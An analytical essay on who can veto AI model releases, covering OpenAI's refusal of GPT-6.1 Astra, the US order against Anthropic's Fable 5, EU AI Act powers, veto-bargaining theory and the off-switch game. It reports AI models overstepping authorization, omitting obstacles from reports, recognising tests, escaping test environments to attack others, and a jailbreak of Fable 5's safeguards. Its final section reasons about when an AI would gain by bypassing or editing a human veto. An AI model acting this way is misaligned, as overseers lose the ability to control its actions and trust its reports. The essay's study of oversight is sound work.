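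This refusal was binding on a researcher at OpenAI, who could not run the project until it met the standard, whether or not she agreed. But management could revise the decision, because management also wrote the standard and judged who had met it.

OpenAI later built a more permanent way to stop models in use. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad por el riesgo* (2026) describes Control Room, a central system that monitors the tasks OpenAI's models are carrying out and can halt them. This time, OpenAI introduced the system, tested the model's behaviour and improved the isolation of its research environments before it widened internal use of GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November.

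### The refusal of GPT-6.1 Astra

The clearest case of a company rejecting its own finished model is OpenAI's announcement on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said in a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for "staying within scope and authorization". The model also fell short in how it reported its work to users.

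Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a program, and the agent finds that it needs access to a server. An agent that stays within scope would stop and ask, but another might use a colleague's password that it found in an old file. If it then reports only that the program works, the programmer won't know there was anything to object to.

Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra gave up less often than earlier models, so OpenAI went without a real improvement, at least for a time, when it refused the model. Customers could keep using GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI lost less by refusing the new version than a company with nothing else to sell would have.

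It is less clear who made the decision. Beaumont's Associated Press report, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, attributes it to concerns OpenAI's researchers had raised. Press accounts of Jain's statement don't reveal whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended the refusal, whether the board was involved, or what score the model would have needed. Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, pointed out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that OpenAI had not publicly defined scope and authorisation. He welcomed the decision but argued that such choices should not depend solely on a company's voluntary process.

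The refusal held, although the Associated Press had called it a delay. On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) described the earlier version as scrapped. The refusal seems to have covered only the larger of two models, since Infobae's price comparison implies that customers could buy the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol.

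OpenAI was under some pressure to release a replacement. Bloomberg noted that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and that Anthropic's shares were due to start trading within days. OpenAI had also paused training of its most capable systems in September, and had only recently resumed after cutting off the models' internet access.

It is hard to judge whether GPT-6.2 Astra fixed the faults of GPT-6.1. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the safety report OpenAI published with the new models. The models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether they behave as intended, but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". This looks similar to one of the two faults that led OpenAI to reject GPT-6.1. According to Infobae, OpenAI said it was investigating the cause.

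However, the comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, so GPT-6.2 might still be much better than the refused version. Alternatively, OpenAI may have been more willing to tolerate the fault the second time. Outsiders cannot tell which without a published pass mark. The new model also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. This makes good results less reassuring, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test than it would in ordinary use.

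Nobody outside OpenAI's management appears to have forced the September refusal, and no rule appears to have stopped management from reversing it a week later. The refusal was effective because the people who made it also controlled the model's release. The reviewer at the first bank in the earlier example has a different kind of power, since that reviewer's refusal stands even when the head of lending disagrees.

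### Refusals that nobody announces

These cases are a poor guide to how often companies refuse to release models, because outsiders hear about only some of the refusals. The Wall Street Journal first reported the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, but customers were likely to ask about a missing flagship model anyway. A company can cancel a model that nobody is expecting without telling anyone outside. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, declined to tell the Associated Press in 2025 whether the committee had ever halted a release, because its proceedings are confidential.

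Two developers can have the same public records of refusals even if one refuses new versions ten times as often. Suppose each considers 20 versions in a year. The first refuses ten and announces one of the refusals, while the second refuses one and announces it. Even the true refusal rates would not show which developer was more careful, because the first might build worse models.

The public mostly hears about overruled objections that turned out to be right, which makes testers look more reliable than they may be and the executives who overrule them look more reckless. Some testers' doubts about OpenAI's GPT-4o update became public because the update went wrong. If users had been happy with it, OpenAI would have had little reason to mention those doubts.

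OpenAI could publish how many versions its Safety Advisory Group reviewed each year, how often the group advised against release, and how often the chief executive went ahead anyway. These figures wouldn't reveal anything about an unreleased model. OpenAI's framework already requires it to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and lets employees ask for a summary.

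## What can people outside the company refuse?

People outside a company can respond to a model they object to by forbidding, delaying, inspecting or refusing to buy it. Very few can forbid it. The clearest example of outsiders forbidding a model came in June 2026, when an order from the United States government led Anthropic to switch off a model that had been on sale for three days.

### The order against Fable 5

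Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners who defend computer networks. Researchers at Amazon got around Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify weaknesses in software and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of their report, and on 12 June it barred all foreign nationals from using either version, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* describes this as the first known American use of export controls for such a purpose.

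The order left American customers free to use both versions. But it took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both versions off for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and the Chinese company Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could find the same weaknesses. If so, the order was probably a false rejection, because attackers could get the same help elsewhere while honest customers lost a better model. However, Anthropic ran the tests itself and had an obvious interest in that result.

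Anthropic then trained a new filter, which by its own figures blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also blocks more harmless programming requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, with conditions that went well beyond the filter, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to report malicious activity and to cooperate on protocols for these two models and future ones, and that his department could reimpose the controls. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes him as saying that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

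No published rule had required Anthropic to get approval or set out the criteria for it. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of its security concern. The company wants government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set by statute and based on technical facts.

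That month the government also asked OpenAI, without ordering it, to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners and postpone the full launch. OpenAI complied, though Altman said publicly that this wasn't "quite the process that we think is optimal". OpenAI could in principle have refused, but the government had just acted against a rival's best model.

### What the European Commission can do

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which people can use for many different tasks. The Act's *Article 93*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, allows the Commission to request that a developer restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

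Article 93 requires little of the Commission before it acts. Any measure must be "necessary and appropriate". To request particular safeguards against a risk, the Commission must also have evaluated the model and found a serious and substantiated concern that the risk affects the EU as a whole. The article sets no such condition for a withdrawal, although the Commission would struggle to defend one in court without similar evidence. The Commission may hold talks with the developer first, but it doesn't have to. If the developer offers safeguards during those talks, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter.

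In most cases the Commission would probably begin by testing the model. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026) sets out how. The Commission issues a decision that specifies what access it needs and by when. It can ask for the model's weights (the internal numbers that training produces), its source code, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer turn off any logging that would record what the testers do. This is valuable because a developer that knew the test questions could train the model to do well on them.

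After a withdrawal request, a model stays on sale until the developer removes it, and the Commission can fine a developer that doesn't. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, gives the maximum fine as 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. Three per cent of annual turnover is about 11 days' revenue. A developer that earned much more than that from a model in Europe might prefer to keep selling it and pay the fine, unless it expected further fines. The request is legally binding but weaker than the reviewer's veto at the first bank in the earlier example, which the bank's computers enforced.

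In an emergency, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens a formal case. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the Act protects, and the Commission must have initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act. The measures include keeping a model off the market, so the Commission could stop a release that hasn't happened yet. Suppose a developer is about to launch a model that helps users design dangerous viruses, and the Commission learns that the developer skipped the required risk assessment. The Commission could block the launch. It would have a harder case if the developer had done everything the Act requires and the model was still dangerous.

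A developer might also challenge an emergency order in court. The Act itself refers to requesting a withdrawal, while the power to order one in an emergency appears in a regulation meant to settle procedure.

None of this requires a developer to wait for approval. If the Commission does nothing, the model goes on sale, so its oversight depends heavily on how many models it can examine. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

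So far the Commission has mostly asked questions, and it does not appear to have made any developer withdraw a model. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that it sent its first formal requests on 24 August. It also opened a complaint tool and a whistleblower tool, which let people with no power over a model draw attention to it. In October it wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had broken out of their tests and attacked other organisations, including Hugging Face. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information".

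These cases may also fall outside the Act. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* explains that the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and that legal experts doubt it covers the attacks. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* says the rules don't apply during testing, but start to apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Even if the official is right, the Commission would be acting after the escape. A power to take models off the market also does little about a model that was never put on the market.

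### American reviews that a company can decline

Ten days before the order against Fable 5, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary review of AI models. The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), opens by criticising "overly burdensome regulation" and states that nothing in the part on this review authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. The law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* describes the process. Officials use classified tests of a model's hacking ability to decide whether it is powerful enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Its developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners.

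The review can delay a release if the developer agrees to wait. It also gives officials time to protect government systems against a model that is good at breaking into them, which may be useful even if the release goes ahead. But outsiders can't judge how strict the review is. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the government had finished the rules by early August but had not published them. Neither side has to publish the results or even reveal whether a developer took part, though Altman volunteered that OpenAI had submitted Astra.

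Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that the federal testing centre had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research and received $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Officials had also asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Some people told the Associated Press that this could bring the centre more money and prominence, while critics feared that the White House might soften findings that the industry disliked. Under this arrangement, the centre could influence decisions such as the one on Fable 5 but wouldn't make them.

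The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, asks companies to check themselves. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists its four layers: controls on models during training and use, an internal team to see that the controls work, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives reports from the team and the auditor. The auditor assesses the controls but has no stated power to stop a release. The one-page Accord is voluntary, and it mentions legislation only in suggesting that it may make sense "over time" to turn the steps into law.

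The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which may carry a legal risk. Crowell & Moring, a law firm, notes that plaintiffs have brought antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. If such suits succeed, rival companies would find it harder to agree not to release a certain kind of model, even if each would be willing to hold back if the others did.

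State laws are compulsory, but they mostly require developers to disclose information. New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that prohibited developers from releasing a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban. The final law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even under the original version, the developer would have judged the risk first, and the state would have stepped in only if it disagreed.

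Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which Crowell & Moring single out among the state laws for requiring safety audits. An audit might embarrass a developer into delaying a model, but it can't block the release unless the law requires the developer to wait for the result, and neither state appears to have done that. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which includes third-party evaluation. In October, California passed laws on validating AI auditors. These could make audits more trustworthy, but they don't give auditors a veto.

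### Evaluators who work by invitation

Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to embed independent evaluators inside their companies. An evaluator who works there all year could see much more than a government tester who gets 30 days with a finished model. She could notice, for example, that staff had started to rely on a new version weeks before any committee discussed its release. But she could stop the release only if the company had agreed to wait for her approval, and neither company appears to have agreed to that.

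The law obliges developers to admit the Commission's outside experts, who can test a model without the developer watching. An embedded evaluator sees only what her agreement with the company allows, and the company can decline to renew it. The British government's AI Security Institute regularly tests new models before release, but it too depends on developers choosing to share them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that the White House asked both companies to withhold new models from the institute until American officials had tested them. Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1, but the institute did test GPT-6 Astra before its release.

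An evaluator who cannot stop a release can still publish a warning if she is allowed to. The Commission's experts must keep what they learn confidential, but they report to an authority that can act on it. An embedded evaluator bound by the same confidentiality would report only to the company, and would have about as much influence as GPT-4o's testers had when OpenAI overrode their doubts. Amazon's researchers had no veto over Fable 5 either, but their findings led to its withdrawal because the government found out about them.

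Another difficulty is who pays the evaluator. Newman and colleagues argue that industry-run schemes can't be called independent, because the leading developers provide almost all the money. When the Commission chooses an expert, it has to consider any contracts between the expert and the developer over at least the previous 12 months. By that standard, an embedded evaluator on the developer's payroll would look compromised. Newman and colleagues want governments, universities and civil society to help measure risk and decide how much is too much. They compare AI with food and medicines, where manufacturers are not the only judges of whether their products are safe.

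### What customers can refuse

Customers can stop paying for a model, and in August 2025 many ChatGPT users threatened to. On the 7th, OpenAI released GPT-5 to replace GPT-4o and removed the older model from the menu. Some users had built their work around GPT-4o's habits, and others treated it as a companion and found the new model cold. They protested on Reddit and other sites. Within about a day Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, and OpenAI did so. He also promised plenty of notice if the company ever retired it.

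OpenAI gave that notice on 29 January 2026 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT 15 days later, on 13 February. Users protested again, but the company went ahead. It said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. This understates the demand, since the large majority of users were on the free version and could not choose it. But OpenAI probably expected to lose fewer subscribers than it would have in August, which seems a likely reason the first protest worked and the second didn't.

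It is also unclear whether the users were right to reject GPT-5. OpenAI had withdrawn the flattering April 2025 update to GPT-4o, but some of the warmth they missed may still have come from the model's tendency to flatter. If so, GPT-4o was bad for its users and also made them more likely to refuse its replacement.

A customer can refuse a successor version only while the developer still runs the old one, and the developer decides how long that is. Developers publish retirement dates for businesses, which often connect their own software to a particular version. Anthropic's policy in 2025 promised at least 60 days' notice, and the company sometimes gave more. It announced the retirement of Claude Opus 3 on 30 June 2025 and switched it off on 5 January 2026. A hospital might need four months to check a new version before doctors may use it. Six months' notice would give it time to test the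 successor, reject it and look for another supplier, but with only 60 days it would have to use a version it hadn't finished checking or do without.

The hospital would be in a stronger position if it had the model's weights. Some developers publish them, and anyone who downloads a copy can run it for as long as they like, whatever the developer releases next. Two days before OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, it published the weights of another model, gpt-oss. People who downloaded gpt-oss can still use it, but GPT-4o's users had no copy to run. Anyone who keeps an old model running has to provide the hardware and deal with any security flaws that are discovered. The larger version of gpt-oss needs a specialised chip with 80 gigabytes of memory.

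Open weights help customers refuse a new model, but they make it harder for governments to get a released model withdrawn. The US government could get Fable 5 switched off within hours because it ran only on computers that Anthropic and its business partners controlled. If Anthropic had published the weights, it could have stopped offering the model, but the copies already downloaded would have kept working. A recall of an open-weight model under Article 93 would also leave downloaded copies working.

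### Which of these powers are vetoes?

Of the outsiders considered here, only the European Commission and the US government can in effect veto a model's release. A customer can refuse to use a new version herself, but only until the old one is no longer available. Auditors, embedded evaluators and the British institute can influence a release but cannot stop it.

Neither government's power is strictly a veto. The Commission can request specific safeguards as well as stop a model, while the American export controls restrict only foreigners' access. Under those controls, everyone lost access to Fable 5 because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign. A developer that checked its customers' nationality in advance could obey the same order and keep selling the model to Americans.

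Both governments also have to act to stop a model. If they miss a danger, or don't have the staff to look for it, the developer can release the model without outside approval.

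## How much does a veto achieve when someone else writes the proposal?

An overseer whose approval is compulsory can still only respond to what the developer proposes. A standard political science model, from Romer and Rosenthal's *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978), shows how much this limits her. The paper studies local votes on public spending. An official such as a school superintendent proposes a budget, and the voters can accept or reject it but can't propose a smaller one. If they reject it, they get a fallback that the law usually fixes in advance, such as last year's budget or no budget at all. An official who wants to spend as much as possible, and who knows what the voters want, therefore proposes the largest budget that a majority finds at least as good as the fallback.

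Romer and Rosenthal wrote about schools and bridges, so applying their analysis to AI is an inference. But a developer that asks for approval of a new AI model is in much the same position as the superintendent.

### A worked example

Suppose we rate the autonomy of the AI model that customers end up using from 0 to 10. At 0 they have no model, and at 10 they have one that works for days without asking permission. The overseer prefers 4, and likes other levels less the farther they are from 4. The developer prefers 10, and would release a model at that level if nobody could refuse it.

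If a refusal leaves customers with no model, the fallback is 0, which is four steps from what the overseer wants. A proposal of 8 is also four steps away, so she has no reason to refuse it, and the developer gets 8. (Romer and Rosenthal assume that people who are indifferent accept. If she didn't, the developer could propose 7.9.)

If a refusal keeps the current model, at 3, in use, the fallback is only one step from her preference of 4. She therefore refuses anything above 5, so the developer proposes 5.

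If a refusal makes customers switch to a rival's new model at 9, the overseer would gladly accept something lower. But the developer has no reason to offer it, so the outcome is 9 whether she approves or refuses.

| What a refusal leads to | Fallback | What the overseer accepts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 0 | 0 to 8 | 8 |
| The current model stays in use | 3 | 3 to 5 | 5 |
| The current model stays, and already suits her | 4 | Only 4 | 4 |
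| Customers switch to a rival's model | 9 | 0 to 9 | 9 |

The overseer has the same formal power in every row, but the outcome varies from 4 to 9, so how much her veto achieves depends on the fallback. *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* (Cameron and McCarty, 2004) gives the general rule that if she prefers p and the fallback q is lower, she accepts anything from q up to 2p − q. Lowering the fallback by one unit therefore raises the highest proposal the developer can get past her by one unit.

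In all four rows, the outcome is exactly as far from the overseer's preference of 4 as the fallback is. The veto protects her from anything worse than the fallback, but the developer takes all the benefit of a new release. She does better than the fallback only when the developer's preference is close to hers. If the fallback were 0 and the developer preferred 6, the developer would propose 6, and she would be two steps from her preference instead of four.

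### Improving the fallback

Romer and Rosenthal's model implies that voters may be better off when officials can raise some tax without asking them. If the alternative to the superintendent's budget is no school, voters will approve almost anything. In Oregon, each school district could raise a certain sum without a vote, based on its spending in 1916 plus 6 per cent a year. Romer and Rosenthal predicted that districts with a large 1916 base would later spend less than similar districts with a small one, because their voters could refuse a budget without closing the schools. They were still developing a test of this prediction when they published.

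For AI, the equivalent fallback is to keep the old model running after a refusal. The superintendent can't change the fallback, but a developer often can, because it decides when to retire its models. If the developer withdraws the current model before asking for approval of the successor, the fallback drops from 3 to 0 and the outcome rises from 5 to 8, even though the overseer's powers haven't changed. A rule requiring the developer to keep the old version in service for a year after any refusal would prevent this.

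Such a rule does not stop a rival from releasing at 9. To prevent that, the overseer would need authority over the rival too, or the rival would have to agree to hold back. The competitor clauses in company policies address the same problem.

An overseer could also gain some influence over the proposal. If she could amend it, she would choose 4, but she would then have more than a veto. A smaller change would be for the developer to submit several versions and let her pick one or refuse them all. The developer might volunteer to do this. According to *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (2020), a proposer who doesn't know what the veto holder will reject can do best by offering a menu, and the veto holder then often gets her first choice.

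### Refusing part of a package

An item veto, which lets its holder strike out parts of a proposal, sounds better for the overseer than having to take or leave the whole. But it can leave her worse off, as some invented numbers show. (They are an illustration, not a published result.)

Suppose a new version reports its mistakes more honestly, which the overseer values at 5 points, but can also spend customers' money without asking, which she values at −4. If she must accept or reject the whole version, she accepts it and gains 1 point, whereas she would gain 5 if she could remove the ability to spend.

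However, an item veto helps the overseer only if the developer would offer honest reporting even without the spending. Suppose the developer loses 1 point from the reporting and gains 6 from the spending, so it includes the reporting only to win her approval for the spending. If it expects her to strike out the spending, it will offer neither, and she gets nothing instead of 1 point. The overseer should therefore want an item veto when the developer has its own reasons to build the parts she likes.

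An overseer also can't strike out some parts of a new model. A developer can switch off a model's access to a bank account, but it can't delete a habit that training has spread across the model's weights. An overseer probably couldn't have approved GPT-6.1 Astra's persistence while rejecting its tendency to overstep.

### Refusing more than once

The overseer can't get a better offer by refusing the first one if the developer knows exactly what she wants. Cameron and McCarty describe a proof by Primo (2002) that repeating the game any number of times leaves the proposals unchanged. In the last round, she would accept 8 because the alternative is 0. The developer knows this, so it has no reason to offer less than 8 in any earlier round.

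In this version of the model she never refuses anything, because the developer never proposes anything it knows she would reject. A safety committee that has never stopped a release might therefore have no power, or it might have so much that nobody brings it a model it would refuse. The proceedings of OpenAI's committee are confidential, but even if it said it had never stopped a release, we still wouldn't know how much power it has.

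Refusing becomes more useful when the developer doesn't know how strict the overseer is. Cameron and McCarty give an example, with numbers multiplied by ten here to fit the autonomy scale. The fallback is 0 and the developer wants 10. The overseer is either strict, preferring 2.5 and accepting nothing above 5, or lenient, preferring 6 but willing to accept 10. A developer that thinks she is probably lenient may ask for 10 first and come down to 5 if she refuses.

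A lenient overseer who foresees this may refuse 10 even though she prefers it to nothing. 10 is four steps from her preference, 5 is one step away, and having no model is six steps away. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the developer gives up after a refusal instead of coming back with 5. Refusing then leaves her 2.5 steps away on average, which is better than accepting 10. If the chance of its giving up is over 60 per cent, she does better to accept. The developer can anticipate this reasoning. Once lenient overseers also refuse, a refusal no longer proves that the overseer is strict, so the developer has less reason to offer 5.

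American presidents do seem to bargain in this way. Cameron, in *Veto Bargaining*, describes how presidents facing a hostile Congress use vetoes and veto threats to win concessions. His review with McCarty reports substantial support for the theory in data from after the Second World War, though he was partly reviewing his own work. Even a bluff can win a concession, because Congress can't always tell which bills the president would veto.

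A reputation for refusing is most useful to someone who expects to review many more proposals. In McCarty's (1997) model, Congress concedes more early in a presidency, when the president has a reason to look strict, and less as his term runs out. If the same is true of AI, a reviewer whose appointment ends next month will get worse proposals than one with years to go.

### Adding more vetoes

A second overseer with her own veto can limit the proposer further, but only if she is harder to satisfy than the first. Suppose the fallback is again the current model at 3, so the first overseer accepts up to 5. If the second prefers 3.5, she refuses anything above 4, and the outcome falls from 5 to 4. If she prefers 2, she refuses any increase and the current model stays. If she prefers 6, she accepts everything the first accepts, so her veto changes nothing.

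*Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000) calls this last case absorption, where a veto holder has no effect because their views lie between those of the others. Otherwise, the more people must agree to a change, and the further apart their views are, the fewer changes can satisfy them all. Five managers who vote by majority hold one veto between them, but if they must agree unanimously, each has a veto. Tsebelis points to the Single European Act of the 1980s, which let European governments decide many questions by a large majority instead of unanimously. They introduced hundreds of laws and completed the single market within five years.

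Adding vetoes favours the status quo, which isn't always the safer option. Suppose the model in use is at 9 and a new version would be at 5. An executive who prefers 10 and holds a veto could keep the old model running. In *Veto Players*, Tsebelis (2002) doesn't treat stability as good in itself, because its value depends on whether people like what they already have.

People who face a veto may also try to get around it. When President François Mitterrand of France refused to sign government decrees, the right-wing majority introduced the same measures in parliament as ordinary bills, which he couldn't veto. Similarly, a developer whose overseer can veto only new versions might avoid a veto by calling its next model an update.

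### What the model leaves out

A single scale can't describe a new version that is more careful with money but more reckless with files. Cameron and McCarty expect most of the simple results to hold when a proposal has several dimensions, provided each side acts as one person. They are less confident about the results that involve reputation.

The original model also assumes that the proposer knows the other side's preferences and makes one final offer. Allowing further offers makes little difference if the proposer does know those preferences, but it matters a lot if the proposer doesn't. An overseer who expects the developer to return with a better version, as OpenAI did seven weeks after dropping GPT-6.1 Astra, can risk refusing more often.

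People may also refuse offers that the model predicts they will accept. In the "ultimatum game", one person proposes how to divide some money, and both get nothing if the other refuses. Players sometimes turn down a small share, perhaps out of a sense of fairness, and proposers tend to offer more than theory predicts. Cameron and McCarty warned in 2004 that this game differs from veto bargaining, and they knew of little or no experimental work by political scientists on veto bargaining itself. But if overseers react the same way, a developer that could get 8 in theory might be wise to ask for less.

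### When the developer also supplies the evidence

The overseer in the worked example knows how much autonomy she is approving. In practice, the developer usually knows more about its model than an overseer does, and it chooses which version to submit.

*The Cherry-Picking Trap* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2026) shows that when someone else chooses the proposal, an overseer can have good reason to refuse proposals that would benefit her. In the paper's example, a proposer picks one of eight possible policies. About 86 per cent of all policies would benefit both sides, but those that benefit him most harm the overseer. She can judge the proposal only a quarter of the time. If she approved everything she couldn't judge, he would pick his favourite so often that she would lose on average. If she refused everything she couldn't judge, he would propose only policies that were good for her too, and she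 would be wrong to refuse them.

She therefore approves about 17 per cent of the proposals that she can't judge. He proposes something good for both sides 84 per cent of the time, but only 34 per cent of his proposals pass. Both would gain if he could commit to proposing only policies that benefit both. Even a random choice from the eight would raise his average gain from 0.58 to 0.90 and hers from 0.10 to 1.03.

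If the eight policies were eight trained versions of a model, the developer could publish its rule for choosing among them before it saw their test results. It could also help the overseer examine the models herself. Ali and colleagues find that both sides can benefit when the responder can judge proposals more often, mainly because more proposals pass. A menu helps if it includes enough of the possible policies, but a short menu can make approval even less likely.

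The developer may also design the test on which the overseer relies. *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (Kim, Kim and Van Weelden, 2023) studies a proposer who can do this but cannot lie about the result. To apply this approach to the autonomy scale with invented numbers, suppose a new model is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable. The overseer would prefer 7 if it is reliable and 1 if it is not. Her loss is the square of the distance from her preferred level, so large errors count heavily. If she vetoes the proposal, the current model stays at 3. Without a test, she goes by the average of her two preferred levels, 4, and accepts at most 5.

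The developer now designs a test that every reliable model passes, along with one in eleven unreliable ones. If a model passes, it has an 11 in 12 chance of being reliable, so her average preference rises to 6.5 and she accepts a proposal of 10. If it fails, she keeps the current model. The average outcome is about 6.8, compared with 5 without a test.

The overseer gains nothing from this test, even though she knows exactly how it works. Her average loss is 10, the same as if she refused every proposal. It would be 6.5 if no unreliable model could pass the test. The developer has let through just enough unreliable models to cancel the benefit she would have got from the information.

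Kim and colleagues find that control over information helps the proposer most when the two sides start far apart. If the overseer would want more than the fallback in any case, the proposer does best by revealing nothing. An overseer who can choose her own test, as the European Commission can, doesn't have this problem, though she still needs people who can design a good test.

She may also depend on the developer for information about its rivals. In the original example, where only distance counts and the current model is at 3, she accepts at most 5. Suppose the developer convinces her that if she refuses, there is an even chance that customers will switch to a rival's model at 9. She will then expect refusing to leave her three steps from her preference on average, so she will accept 7.

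## Would an AI leave the human veto in place?

A veto only works if the AI system doesn't bypass it. An agent that can edit files may be able to edit the file that lists which actions need approval, and an agent that writes reports can leave out whatever would make an overseer refuse. Even without a fear of death, a machine whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to keep people away from its off switch, because it can't fetch coffee once it is off.

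The argument is weaker for a machine with several goals. Thorstad (2026) points out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that staying switched on may help with one goal and conflict with another, such as respecting what people want. Much of the research on this problem is about how to give machines a goal of the second kind.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a machine that would have a reason to leave its off switch alone. Its goal is to benefit a particular person, but it is uncertain exactly what she wants. It is considering an action that would be worth U to her, where U may be positive or negative. It can act at once, which is worth U; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and let her either allow it, for U, or switch the machine off, for 0.

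She knows U, while the machine has only a probability for each possible value. If it acts at once, the average result is E[U]. If it defers and she is a perfect judge, she allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. The result is then the larger of U and 0, which averages E[max(U, 0)].

Deferring to a perfect judge is never worse than acting. Deferring yields the larger of U and 0, which is always at least U, so its average is at least the average of U. If the action could turn out either good or bad, deferring is strictly better, because the machine benefits from knowledge that only the judge has.

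*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) retells an example from Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. Rob, an AI assistant, is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking it is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, there is a 60 per cent chance that Alice approves, and the hotels she approves are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. Asking is worth 8 more because it avoids the 40 per cent of cases in which she would dislike the hotel, where the average loss is 20 (0.4 × 20 = 8).

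A machine has reason to wait for a person's decision only if a refusal carries information about whether the action is bad. It would gain nothing by waiting to see whether lightning struck it, because lightning would stop good and bad actions alike. If the machine regards the person's refusals as equally arbitrary, it has no reason to wait for them either.

### When the human makes mistakes

Suppose Alice gives the wrong answer with probability e. Correctly approving a good hotel then adds 18(1 − e) points on average, and wrongly approving a bad one subtracts 8e. Asking is therefore worth 18(1 − e) − 8e = 18 − 26e, which is more than the 10 points from booking at once if e is below about 0.31. Above that, Rob serves her better by not asking.

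False rejections can give Rob a reason to bypass Alice's veto, but false approvals don't. If Alice approves everything, asking her is worth 10, the same as booking at once, so Rob has no reason to avoid her veto or to keep it. If she catches every bad hotel but also refuses half of the good ones, asking is worth only 9, and Rob does better to book without asking. An AI would have little reason to bypass reviewers like the testers in Anthropic's experiment, most of whom approved a dangerous command, but it might have a strong reason to bypass a strict overseer who prevents far more harm.

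*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) shows that the machine's choice depends on five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average benefit if it is good, its average harm if it is bad, and how reliably the human judges good actions and bad ones. Deferring is better than acting when the expected harm the human would prevent is greater than the expected benefit the human would wrongly refuse. This holds whatever the machine believes about the action's value and however the human errs.

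Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that people err mostly when little is at stake. Suppose Alice has a 38 per cent chance of misjudging a hotel worth 5 to her, but less than a 1 per cent chance of misjudging one worth 50. If her error rate falls in this way as the stakes rise, she is wrong about 14 per cent of the time overall, and asking her is worth about 16.5. If she made the same number of mistakes but spread them evenly across high and low stakes, asking her would be worth about 14.4. The assumption is reasonable for hotels, but a plan with very high stakes may also be very hard to understand, and people could then err most when the stakes are highest.

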